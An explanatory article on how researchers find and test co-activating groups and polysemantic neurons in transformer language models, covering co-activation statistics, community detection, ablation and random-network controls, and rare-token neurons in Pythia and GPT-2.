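# Co-activating neuron groups and polysemantic neurons in language models

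## Neurons, features and subnetworks: the terms of the question

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside such a network to work out how it arrives at its predictions. The smallest part they usually examine is the neuron, but many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. Some researchers therefore study groups of neurons instead of single ones. They think that the neurons in a group are active together and stay inactive while other groups are active, and that these groups are the functional parts of the model. Other researchers still treat the single neuron as the unit, and a third group instead uses directions that run across all the neurons of a layer.

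### The MLP layer and its neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds one vector of numbers for each token, the residual stream, and sends it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another's. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process every position separately and contain about two-thirds of the parameters. Leaving attention aside, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, write the work of MLP layer $\ell$ on token $t$ as

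$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + W_{\text{proj}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{fc}\,\gamma\big(h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big) + b_{fc}\right) + b_{\text{proj}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the residual stream and $\gamma$ rescales it. The matrix $W_{fc}$ turns the result into a longer list of numbers, one for each neuron, and $b_{fc}$ adds a constant to each. The function $\sigma$ then acts on every number separately, leaving large positive values almost unchanged and squashing negative ones to nearly zero. Finally, $W_{\text{proj}}$ maps the list back to the size of the residual stream.

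A neuron is one entry in that middle list, and its activation on a token is the value of the entry after $\sigma$:

$$a_i = \sigma\big(w_i \cdot \gamma(h_t) + b_i\big)$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W_{fc}$. If $v_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{proj}}$, the layer adds to the residual stream the sum of all the $a_i v_i$, plus a constant. A neuron whose activation is near zero contributes almost nothing on that token, and a strongly active one contributes a large multiple of its own fixed vector. Later layers receive only the sum, which is why it makes sense to ask what several neurons do in combination.

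Llama and several other recent model families use a gated variant, which Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, give as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that two lists are multiplied entry by entry, so each activation is now a product of two terms and can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes every neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice, once for positive activations and once for negative ones. Any definition of an "active" neuron in such a model has to specify whether negative values count.

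The nonlinearity $\sigma$ gives a reason to inspect single neurons rather than arbitrary mixtures of them. Without $\sigma$, one could rotate the whole list of hidden values, mixing every neuron with every other, and build the reverse rotation into $W_{\text{proj}}$. The model would compute the same thing, and there would be no more reason to expect meaning in a single entry than in any mixture. Because $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, the rotation changes the result. The neurons therefore form what Gurnee and colleagues call a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture singles out. This makes a single neuron more likely to be meaningful by itself, but doesn't guarantee it. The residual stream has no elementwise nonlinearity, so there is no such reason to inspect its individual entries.

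### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input, or of the upcoming output, that the model represents in one neuron or across many. Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition. Gurnee and colleagues use a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as being in French. In the 70-million-parameter model, the smallest of the open Pythia family, they found a neuron that is active on French text and on little else. When they held its activation at zero, the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by an average of 8 per cent on French sequences and hardly changed on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, doing the same to one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent.

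Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated features. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the same small model, for example, is active on "factors" in "prime factors", on "International Coven", and on many other word sequences. Its strongest activations are a poor guide to the rest. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who looked only at those top examples would have taken the neuron for a detector of one German word stem.

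The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in one layer that all respond to the phrase "social security". Each neuron also responds to much else, but the sum of their activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed. The drawback of superposition is interference, since each neuron's activation is evidence for several features at once.

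Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, because if a layer reacts to many more features than it has neurons, its neurons must on average react to more than one. However, neurons can also appear polysemantic without superposition. For example, a layer that has to multiply two quantities $x$ and $y$ can use the identity $xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2$, and some of its neurons will then respond when either quantity is large, although there are only two quantities to represent. A neuron may also appear polysemantic because it tracks a single concept for which people have no word. Polysemanticity is thus something researchers observe relative to the concepts they use, and superposition is a hypothesis about its cause.

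The standard tool for recovering features from superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network trained on a model's activations. Its encoder turns the activations on a token into a long list of values, one for each SAE unit and nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then adds up the directions that belong to the few non-zero units to rebuild the original activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) puts the number of SAE units in the largest open collection at the time, which covered two Gemma 2 models, at tens of millions. Much of this literature calls the units "features", and some papers use the word for a neuron's activation. An SAE unit is better thought of as a candidate feature, because the training rewards faithful reconstruction with few active units and does not test whether the model uses the unit's direction.

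Researchers also disagree about how much an SAE improves on the neurons themselves. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that a network's concepts need not correspond to its neurons, but report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE units.

### How far single neurons can be described

If most neurons stood for one thing each, a short phrase would describe most of them. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) tested this on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 text examples through GPT-2, showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most, and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron, using only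 the explanation to predict its activation on each token of a text. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

GPT-4's explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, about 1.7 per cent. OpenAI's team counted just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 and acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. The team also searched layer 10 for directions across the layer's neurons that were easy to explain. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. Some of that gain is to be expected, because the search optimised the same score. Still, the result suggests that the layer contained explainable quantities and that single neurons were often the wrong place to look for them.

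*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the explanations in which GPT-4 had most confidence had high error rates. It also found little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role the explanations implied.

These figures are out of date. Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, generated many candidate descriptions for each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the best. On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for a human expert's. The simulator used for scoring had been trained on similar automated descriptions, which may have favoured the automated ones; with a simulator that had no such training, the scores were 0.38 and 0.34. These scores can't be compared with those from 2023, because the model, the texts and the simulator all differ. The test texts were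 also mostly the ones on which a neuron is most active, which can hide what it does on other texts, as in the "Schönhe" example. Choi and colleagues mention "bible" neurons that are active on text with no biblical content.

Later work gives each neuron several descriptions instead of one. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) sorts 1,000 high-activation excerpts per neuron into five clusters and labels each cluster. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that had earlier been labeled "possibly monosemantic", the clusters included quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of meanings vary and finds about 4.5 to 5.5 per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, against 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These counts are rough, because the sample was the 200 most often active neurons in each layer studied, and a neuron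 with more triggers will tend to be active more often. Some of the counted meanings also overlap. A single Llama neuron has separate entries for the town of Rolla, for towns with notable institutions, and for towns anywhere.

Avrahamy and colleagues instead look for a polysemantic neuron's several functions in its weights, without running any text through the model. Their method rotates a weight vector towards nearby directions that each favour a small set of vocabulary tokens. Removing one such direction lowered the neuron's activation on the matching inputs and preserved it on others. In head-to-head comparisons, descriptions assembled from the directions won two to three times as often as those of earlier methods. A polysemantic neuron's behaviour can therefore be separated into distinct functions, at least partly, but how the model keeps those functions distinct when it uses the neuron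 remains an open question.

### Three ways to divide functions among neurons

The simplest arrangement is one neuron per function. Training can push a model towards this. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) examines a transformer trained on Python code with most of its weights forced to zero, and describes its neurons as monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one feature. Under this arrangement, neurons are active together as often as their features occur together in text. A neuron for French and a neuron for the programming language Go will rarely be active together because few passages contain both. Neurons can also be active together without forming a unit. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for a person's gender, for whether the person is alive, and for particular sports. The name of a living female footballer could activate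 all three, though each responds to a different feature.

A second possibility is that neurons form separate groups, each with one function. Each neuron would then be active with the same partners every time. A table of which neurons are active together would show blocks, with strong co-activation within each block and only chance co-activation between blocks, or less than chance where two functions exclude each other. Such blocks would be easy to find, but they would not explain polysemantic neurons, because a neuron in a group with one function should respond only to that function. Anyone who defends separate groups has to argue that the function is broader than it looks, and that "prime factors" and "Schönhe" have something in common.

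Overlapping groups avoid this difficulty. Every neuron serves many functions, and the combination of active neurons identifies the function. But a neuron's partners now change from token to token, so averaging over a large body of text blurs the groups. Suppose that each feature occurs independently on one token in 10,000 and that each neuron serves 50 features, so that it is active on about 0.5 per cent of tokens. If two neurons share exactly one feature, the second will be active on about 2.5 per cent of the tokens where the first is active. That is five times the chance rate, but members of a separate group would almost always be active together. A search for stable blocks could therefore miss the pair, even though both neurons are active every time the shared feature occurs.

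The idea of a co-active group comes from neuroscience. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that cells that are repeatedly active together strengthen their connections and so form a "cell assembly" that acts as a unit. The parallel with language models is loose, because neurons in the same MLP layer are not connected to one another, and training adjusts their weights to reduce prediction error, whether or not they are active together.

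### Active together and acting together

Co-activation concerns only when neurons are active, so neurons that co-activate may do different things. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might add one to a count of sentences. In a model with one neuron of each kind, the two would be active on exactly the same tokens, and every measure of co-activation would put them in one group even though they would have no task in common.

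Neurons can also jointly represent a feature without being active at the same time. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model could represent "this person is an athlete" through a set of neurons for particular sports, only one of which is active for any given athlete. A search for co-active groups would never find this set.

Researchers have to intervene on a group to show that it does something. The common intervention is ablation, in which they replace a neuron's activation with zero or with its average and record how the model's predictions change. A group is necessary for a prediction if ablating it harms the prediction more than ablating the same number of comparable neurons would. It is sufficient if the prediction survives when the group is kept and its neighbours are ablated. A group can be necessary but not sufficient, because it may be one link in a longer chain, or sufficient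 but not necessary, because a duplicate elsewhere may take over when it is removed. In the strict sense, a functional subnetwork is a group of neurons that are active together and that such an intervention has shown to carry out a function.

Researchers can also group neurons by their effects instead of by co-activation. *ADAG* (2026) clusters MLP neurons by their attribution profiles, where attribution estimates how much a unit contributed to a particular prediction, and reports clusters that causally affect the output. Experiments are needed to determine whether such clusters match groups based on co-activation, and the answer can differ between models and tasks.

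## How co-activation and avoidance are measured, and what can imitate them

Two neurons co-activate if they are active on the same tokens more often than expected from their separate rates, and they avoid each other if they are active together less often than expected. To test for either, a researcher runs $N$ tokens of text through the model and records the activation $a_i(t)$ of each neuron $i$ on each token $t$. Several statistics can summarize a pair of these records as a single number. They are sensitive to different things, and most can be high for neurons that have no task in common.

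### Counting coincidences

The simplest method is to set a threshold, treat a neuron as active on a token when its activation is above the threshold, and count. Let $n_i$ and $n_j$ be the numbers of tokens on which two neurons are active, and $n_{ij}$ the number on which both are. If the neurons are independent, the expected number of coincidences is $n_i n_j / N$. A z-score expresses the difference from that expectation in standard deviations:

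$$z_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij} - n_i n_j/N}{\sqrt{\dfrac{n_i n_j (N-n_i)(N-n_j)}{N^2(N-1)}}}$$

If two neurons are each active on 500 of 10,000 tokens (5 per cent), chance alone would make them active together on 25 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.75. Being active together on 60 tokens therefore gives a z-score of about 7, which is strong evidence of co-activation, and never being active together gives about −5.

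The raw count of co-activations would be misleading. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, two independent neurons that are each active on half of the tokens are active together about 2,500 times, while two rare neurons that are active on exactly the same 50 tokens are active together only 50 times. The z-score is near 0 for the common pair and about 100 for the rare one. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses a z-score for this reason, but it counts how often two neurons are both among the most influential for a prediction, not how often both are active.

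Avoidance is much harder to detect than co-activation. In the 5 per cent example, the lowest possible z-score is −5, whereas two neurons active on exactly the same tokens would reach 100. Detecting avoidance is even harder with rarer neurons. If each neuron is active on 0.5 per cent of the 10,000 tokens, chance predicts only 0.25 coincidences, and independent neurons will have none 78 per cent of the time, so finding none is almost no evidence of avoidance. Two such neurons that never coincide would reach a z-score of −5 only after about a million tokens. Most claims that groups of neurons "stay inactive with others" concern sparse neurons, so it matters how many coincidences chance predicts in the sample.

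Small expected counts also produce false positives. Three coincidences between the 0.5 per cent neurons give a z-score of 5.5. Independent neurons reach three or more in about one pair out of 500, far more often than a bell curve would predict. A single MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, or about 103 million pairs, so chance could produce some 200,000 false positives at that rate. Shilov and colleagues discard pairs below a minimum count as well as those below a minimum z-score.

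In a very large corpus, by contrast, even a weak association can have a high z-score. For on/off activity, the z-score is roughly the correlation between the two neurons multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of tokens. Over ten million tokens, a correlation of 0.01 gives a z-score above 30. A high z-score means the association is unlikely to be due to chance, but the association may still be too weak to matter.

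The text itself can also create co-activation. Suppose a fifth of the 10,000 tokens are French, and two neurons are each active on a quarter of the French tokens and on nothing else. Even if the two are independent within French, they will coincide about 125 times instead of 25, for a z-score of 21, because both are active only on French text. This meets the definition of co-activation, but it shows only that the neurons respond to the same kind of document. Avoidance can arise in the same way, as with the neurons for French and for Go.

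### Correlation, cosine similarity and mutual information

A threshold discards the size of the activations. The Pearson correlation keeps it:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (a_i(t)-\bar a_i)(a_j(t)-\bar a_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_i(t)-\bar a_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_j(t)-\bar a_j)^2}}$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's average activation. Cosine similarity is the same expression without the subtraction of the averages:

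$$\cos_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t a_i(t)\,a_j(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_i(t)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t a_j(t)^2}}$$

Mutual information sorts each neuron's activations into ranges and compares the probability of each combination of ranges with the probability under independence:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The table gives all of these for two neurons that are either on or off, each on for 500 of 10,000 tokens. Mutual information is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

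| Coincidences | z-score | Pearson correlation | Cosine similarity | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (total avoidance) | −5.3 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.0026 |
| 25 (independence) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 60 | 7.4 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.0020 |
| 500 (identical activity) | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.199 |

If two on/off neurons are each active at rate $p$ (up to one half), their lowest possible correlation is $-p/(1-p)$, which occurs when they are never active together. This limit approaches zero as the neurons become rarer, and is about −0.05 for neurons active 5% of the time. A researcher who searches for correlations near −1 will therefore miss avoidance among sparse neurons, even when it is total.

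Unequal activation rates also limit how high the correlation can be. If one neuron is active on 0.5 per cent of tokens, another is active on 5 per cent, and the first is active only when the second is, their correlation is just 0.31. Pearson correlation is also sensitive to extreme values. If two independent neurons each have a variance of 1 over 10,000 tokens, adding one token on which both have an activation of 100 raises their correlation from 0 to about 0.5.

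Cosine similarity can be high even for independent neurons, because it doesn't subtract their average activations. Two independent neurons whose averages are both twice their standard deviations have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If activations are never negative, cosine similarity can't be negative either, so its sign can't distinguish co-activation from avoidance. It is useful only when compared with the value the same two neurons would have if they were independent.

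Mutual information can detect nonlinear relationships, such as one neuron being active when another has an intermediate value. *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) uses it to connect neurons into a network. But mutual information has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish co-activation from avoidance. In the table, the two neurons that are never active together have higher mutual information than the two that are active together more than twice as often as chance predicts. A network whose links are weighted by mutual information can therefore connect neurons that avoid each other. Estimates from limited text are also too high on average. With each neuron's activations divided into ten ranges and a sample of 10,000 tokens, the estimate for two independent neurons is typically about 0.004 nats, which is higher than the value for either of those pairs.

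### Effective dimension

Effective dimension describes a whole group in one number. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the group's activations vary most, and gives the variance $\lambda_k$ along each, in decreasing order. Liu and colleagues define the effective dimension of a group of $n$ neurons as the smallest number of directions that together account for 95 per cent of the variance:

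$$d_{\text{eff}} = \min\left\{ d : \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{d}\lambda_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda_k} \ge 0.95 \right\}$$

If the neurons rise and fall together, a few directions can describe most of the variation in their activations. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a low effective dimension as a sign of coordinated activity. They find a lower effective dimension for neurons that matter for rare tokens than for random neurons.

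However, the effective dimension can also be low without any coordination. Suppose one of ten independent neurons has a variance of 100 and the other nine each have a variance of 1. The total variance is 109, and the high-variance neuron supplies 91.7 per cent of it. Adding three of the others brings the share to 94.5 per cent and a fourth brings it to 95.4, so the effective dimension is 5. If all ten neurons had the same variance, each would supply a tenth of the total and the effective dimension would be 10. The first group looks twice as coordinated as the second only because its variances are unequal.

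One neuron with a large variance can bring the effective dimension of a ten-neuron group down to 5. If the neurons had equal variance, coordination alone would produce that value only if every pair had a correlation of about 0.9. The problem is most serious when researchers choose the group by the effect of ablating each neuron, since a neuron whose activation varies widely tends to have a larger effect.

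Rescaling every neuron to the same variance before the analysis removes the artefact. Even then, effective dimension doesn't distinguish co-activation from its opposite, because two neurons whose activations always move in opposite directions also span only one dimension.

### Communities in a graph of neurons

To get from pairs to groups, researchers usually build a graph. Each neuron is a node, and one of the measures above supplies the weight of the link between any two neurons. An algorithm then searches for communities, groups of nodes with denser links to each other than to the rest. The usual score for a proposed division is the modularity

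$$Q = \sum_{c}\left(\frac{W_c}{m} - \frac{K_c^2}{4m^2}\right)$$

where $m$ is the total weight of all links, $W_c$ is the weight of the links inside community $c$, and $K_c$ adds up the link weights of every neuron in $c$, so that a link inside $c$ counts twice. $Q$ is thus the share of link weight that lies inside communities, minus the share one would expect if every neuron kept its total weight but had its partners at random. It is near 0 for an arbitrary division and can't exceed 1.

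There are far too many ways to divide a graph into communities to try them all. The Louvain algorithm, which Liu and colleagues use, starts with each node in its own community and moves single nodes between communities as long as $Q$ rises. It then merges each community into one node and repeats the process. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that up to 25 per cent of the resulting communities were badly connected and up to 16 per cent were disconnected, meaning that some of their nodes had no path between them inside the community. In a graph of neurons, a disconnected community would put unrelated groups under one label. Their own algorithm, Leiden, guarantees that communities are connected, but the communities it finds may still be due to chance.

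Chance alone can produce a high $Q$. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral consider a graph of 200 nodes in which any two have a 2 per cent probability of being linked, so it has no built-in structure. A random division into seven equal modules puts about 8 links inside each module. But there are so many possible divisions that one of them typically has about 36 links inside each module and a $Q$ of nearly 0.5, and an algorithm that maximises $Q$ will look for that division.

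For this reason, *Community detection in graphs* (2009) counts a high $Q$ as significant only if it is clearly above the best $Q$ of random graphs with the same size and the same expected number of links per node. *Hierarchical clustering for graph visualization* (2012) gives a practical version of this test, which clusters about 100 random graphs with the same numbers of links and accepts the original result only if none of them scores higher. Researchers have to add this step themselves because most clustering algorithms can't assess the significance of their results, according to *Community detection in networks* (2016).

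A graph of correlations needs a stricter control than random links. If neuron B has a correlation of 0.8 with both A and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.28. Triangles of linked neurons are therefore more common than in a random graph, even without any larger groups. A safer control is to shuffle the neurons' activations, recompute the links, and cluster the new graph. Liu and colleagues instead compare their neurons with random groups of the same size, which already reach a $Q$ of 0.15 to 0.19. That comparison tests whether the chosen neurons cluster more than ordinary ones, but not whether ordinary ones cluster more than expected by chance.

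Louvain and Leiden also share an assumption that sits badly with polysemantic neurons, because both place each neuron in exactly one community. If neurons work in overlapping groups, the algorithm has to cut some of the groups apart. Shilov and colleagues reduce the problem by running Leiden with a different score, the Constant Potts Model, which replaces the chance term in $Q$ with a constant charge of $\gamma$ for every pair of neurons in the same community:

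$$\sum_{c}\left(W_c - \gamma\,\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2}\right)$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of neurons in community $c$, and a higher $\gamma$ produces smaller communities. They pool the communities from several values of $\gamma$, so a neuron can belong to more than one candidate group. They acknowledge that each run may still split up neurons that work together.

### Ablation and other causal tests

None of these measures can replace ablation, which comes in two forms. Zero ablation removes a neuron's whole contribution to the layer's output. Mean ablation puts the average $\bar a_i$ over a reference text in place of the activation and changes the output by

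$$(\bar a_i - a_i)\,v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the neuron's output vector. The two can give different answers. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on every token, zero ablation removes a constant that later layers may rely on, and the damage can be large. Mean ablation of the same neuron changes nothing. Zero ablation can thus make a neuron look important for one particular function when it only supplies a constant that all functions need, while mean ablation can hide that the constant matters.

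A common measure of the damage is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's original probabilities $p$ for the next token and its probabilities $q$ after the ablation:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is 0 if nothing changes. If the model was certain of a token and gives it a probability of one half after the ablation, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats. Liu and colleagues instead measure the absolute change in prediction error, so a neuron counts as influential whether removing it makes predictions worse or better.

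Shilov and colleagues turn necessity and sufficiency into KL divergences. Let $C$ be the group and $S$ a set of layers that contain some of its neurons. For a given prompt they compute

$$\text{Nec} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,p^{-C_S}\big), \qquad \text{Suff} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,p^{C|S}\big), \qquad \text{LayerNec} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,p^{-S}\big)$$

Here $p^{-C_S}$ is the prediction after zero ablation of the group's neurons in $S$, $p^{C|S}$ is the prediction after zero ablation of all the other MLP neurons in $S$, and $p^{-S}$ is the prediction after zero ablation of both. The last two ablations exclude a few neurons that are influential on a large share of all prompts. A group passes if Nec and LayerNec are high (at least 0.7) and Suff is low (at most 0.2).

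Testing the layers matters because some of them contribute almost nothing to a given prediction. Ablating every neuron outside the group in those layers barely affects the prediction, so any group, including an empty one, would appear sufficient. Even a group that passes is sufficient only within the tested layers, because attention and the remaining MLP layers still work normally.

Researchers also have to decide whether to ablate the neurons one at a time or together. If three neurons each supply enough evidence for the same prediction, removing any one of them doesn't change the prediction, and a researcher who tested them only one at a time would conclude that all three were irrelevant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses this as overdetermination, where several pathways can each produce the behaviour and the others compensate when one is missing. Joint ablation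 reveals the redundancy, and ablating every subset shows how it is distributed. Testing every subset is practical only for small groups, since six neurons already have 64 subsets.

However, a large joint effect can occur even when the neurons don't depend on one another. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and the correct one leads by 6 points before the scores are converted into probabilities. Three neurons each add 3 points to that lead. Removing one neuron lowers the correct token's probability from 99.8 to 95 per cent, a divergence of only 0.04. Removing two lowers it to 50 per cent (0.68), and removing all three lowers it to 5 per cent (3.0). The joint effect is 25 times the sum of the single effects, even though the neurons' contributions to the lead are additive. Converting scores into probabilities creates the apparent cooperation, so researchers should check the scores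 as well.

### Control groups

The usual control for an ablation is to ablate the same number of random neurons from the same layers. This is a weak control for sparse neurons. If each neuron is active on 5 per cent of tokens, a random group of ten will have an average of only 0.5 active neurons on the token under test, and removing inactive neurons changes little. Ablating almost any group of active neurons would have a larger effect than ablating the random group, whether or not the active neurons belong together.

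A more demanding control matches for activity. For each neuron in the group, the researcher selects another from the same layer that is about as active on the same tokens and has an output vector of similar length. If ablating the group still does more damage than ablating the matched neurons, the difference can't come from activity alone.

Shuffling tests whether it matters which neurons are in a group. Shilov and colleagues swap neurons between communities within each layer, which preserves each community's size, its layers and how often each neuron appears. In a smaller run of their experiment, the shuffled communities still passed the causal tests on nearly 3 per cent of prompts, so that figure is the baseline for the real communities' pass rate.

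To test for co-activation, one can shuffle each neuron's activations across tokens, separately from the other neurons. This preserves each neuron's rate, average and variance but removes its timing relative to the others. For the ten independent neurons above, the effective dimension would be 5 both before and after the shuffle, which would show that co-activation doesn't explain the low value. But the two French neurons would still look like a group, because shuffling across the whole text also removes the effect of the language. Shuffling separately within French and non-French passages would reduce the expected difference between the original and shuffled data to zero.

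Whatever control they use, researchers should test a group on different text from the text they found it in. A search through millions of pairs will find some that coincide by chance in that sample, and testing on the same sample will then seem to confirm them. New text helps remove these coincidences, but it can't rule out structure that any network of the same shape would have.

### Results from randomly initialised transformers

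An untrained transformer has random weights and has not learned any functions. If a method finds convincing structure in such a model, finding the same structure in a trained model is not evidence of learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis showed brain regions apparently responding to emotional situations. In a comparable demonstration, 300 sentences from film reviews were run through a language model with random weights, and several directions in its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove this result. Cases are harder when an effect is far above chance but no larger than in a random network.

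Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found such a case with SAEs. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model:

- the normal trained model;
- the model at the very start of training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and variance;
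- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) left in place;
- a control in which the model was trained, but every token received a new random vector each time it occurred.

For 100 units from each SAE, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an explanation and then tried to identify, from the explanation alone, which marked tokens had activated the unit. In many settings it did about as well for the trained model as for the three with random weights. It scored near chance only for the control. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models than for the larger ones.

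In the random models, most units responded to one or a few particular tokens, such as "papers" or "trainers", in every layer. In the trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these units still had accurate explanations. The overall score hid this difference because a unit that responds to a single word is very easy to explain. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score does not establish that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more.

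The likely reason applies to co-activation as well. Language is already sparse, since each word appears in only a small part of the text, and a random network preserves some of that structure. A given token enters the network as the same vector every time, so it will tend to activate the same neurons in the first layers. Those neurons will have high correlations and high z-scores, and a clustering algorithm may well put them in one community, even though the network has learned nothing. Researchers studying co-active groups should therefore repeat their measurements on the same architecture with random weights. This control can't replace ablation, because a random model makes no useful predictions for ablation to damage.

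Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. They set either the directions of its units or the patterns that activate them to random values and kept them fixed, or let the directions move only slightly from a random start. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a causal test, which involves editing the model's behaviour through the SAE's units, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. An intervention can evidently succeed even when the SAE's units are largely arbitrary, so causal tests need random controls as much as measures of co-activation do.

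## Rare-token neurons in Pythia and GPT-2

Most tokens in a model's vocabulary seldom occur in its training text, and models predict these rare tokens less accurately than common ones. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) looked for neurons that specialise in rare tokens. They report a small group in the last MLP layer of Pythia and GPT-2 models that "selectively co-activates while avoiding co-activation with other neurons". The paper's appendix contains most of the numbers needed to check this claim.

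That paper appeared in May 2025. In September the same three researchers published the study of effective dimension and modularity mentioned in the discussion of measures, and Liu published a shorter follow-up alone. All three papers start from the neuroscience theory of Complementary Learning Systems, which holds that the neocortex learns regularities slowly while the hippocampus quickly stores single experiences, including rare ones. The researchers wanted to know whether a transformer develops a similar division of labour during training.

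### Ranking neurons by their effect on rare tokens

Liu and colleagues chose the last MLP layer because no further layer comes between it and the unembedding, the matrix that turns the residual stream into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. They sampled 25,088 tokens from C4, a corpus of web text, and kept those below the median frequency in the training data that were also correctly spelled English words. They then mean-ablated one neuron at a time and recorded the average absolute change in the prediction error $\mathcal{L}$:

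$$\Delta\text{loss}(i) = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,\mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}\big(x^{(-i)}\big)\right|$$

where $x^{(-i)}$ stands for the same input with neuron $i$ held at its average. Neurons that raise the probability of rare tokens form the boosting group, and neurons that lower it form the suppressing group.

The researchers sorted the neurons from most to least influential and plotted influence against rank, with both axes logarithmic. The plot has three parts. In the middle, the points lie close to a straight line, so influence follows a power law:

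$$\log|\Delta\text{loss}| \approx -\kappa\,\log(\text{rank}) + \beta$$

This part contains about 11 per cent of the neurons. The influence of the 87.4 per cent ranked below it falls off much faster than the line. The top 1.7 per cent, which the researchers call the plateau, lie above the line. The plateau would contain about 70 neurons in a layer of 4,096, such as the last one in Pythia-410M. The name is slightly misleading, because influence in the plateau starts higher but declines with rank at about the same slope as in the middle part. Early in training the top neurons lie on the line, and they gradually rise above it.

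The steep fall at the bottom needs no special explanation, because 4,096 random numbers between 0 and 1, plotted the same way, also give a curve that bends down more and more steeply towards the end. Liu and colleagues compare the bend to a phase transition in physics, but the shape of a ranking is weak evidence for that. The plateau is more interesting, because a straight power law would not produce it.

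In September, Liu and colleagues repeated the ranking with a stricter definition of "rare". They took the lowest 15 per cent of tokens by frequency and removed the very rarest, which had given unstable results. The plateau appeared again, this time with about 1 per cent of the neurons. Ranking the neurons by their effect on common tokens instead gave a smooth power law with no plateau. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) found the same contrast in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, with only the top 15 to 20 neurons above the power-law line.

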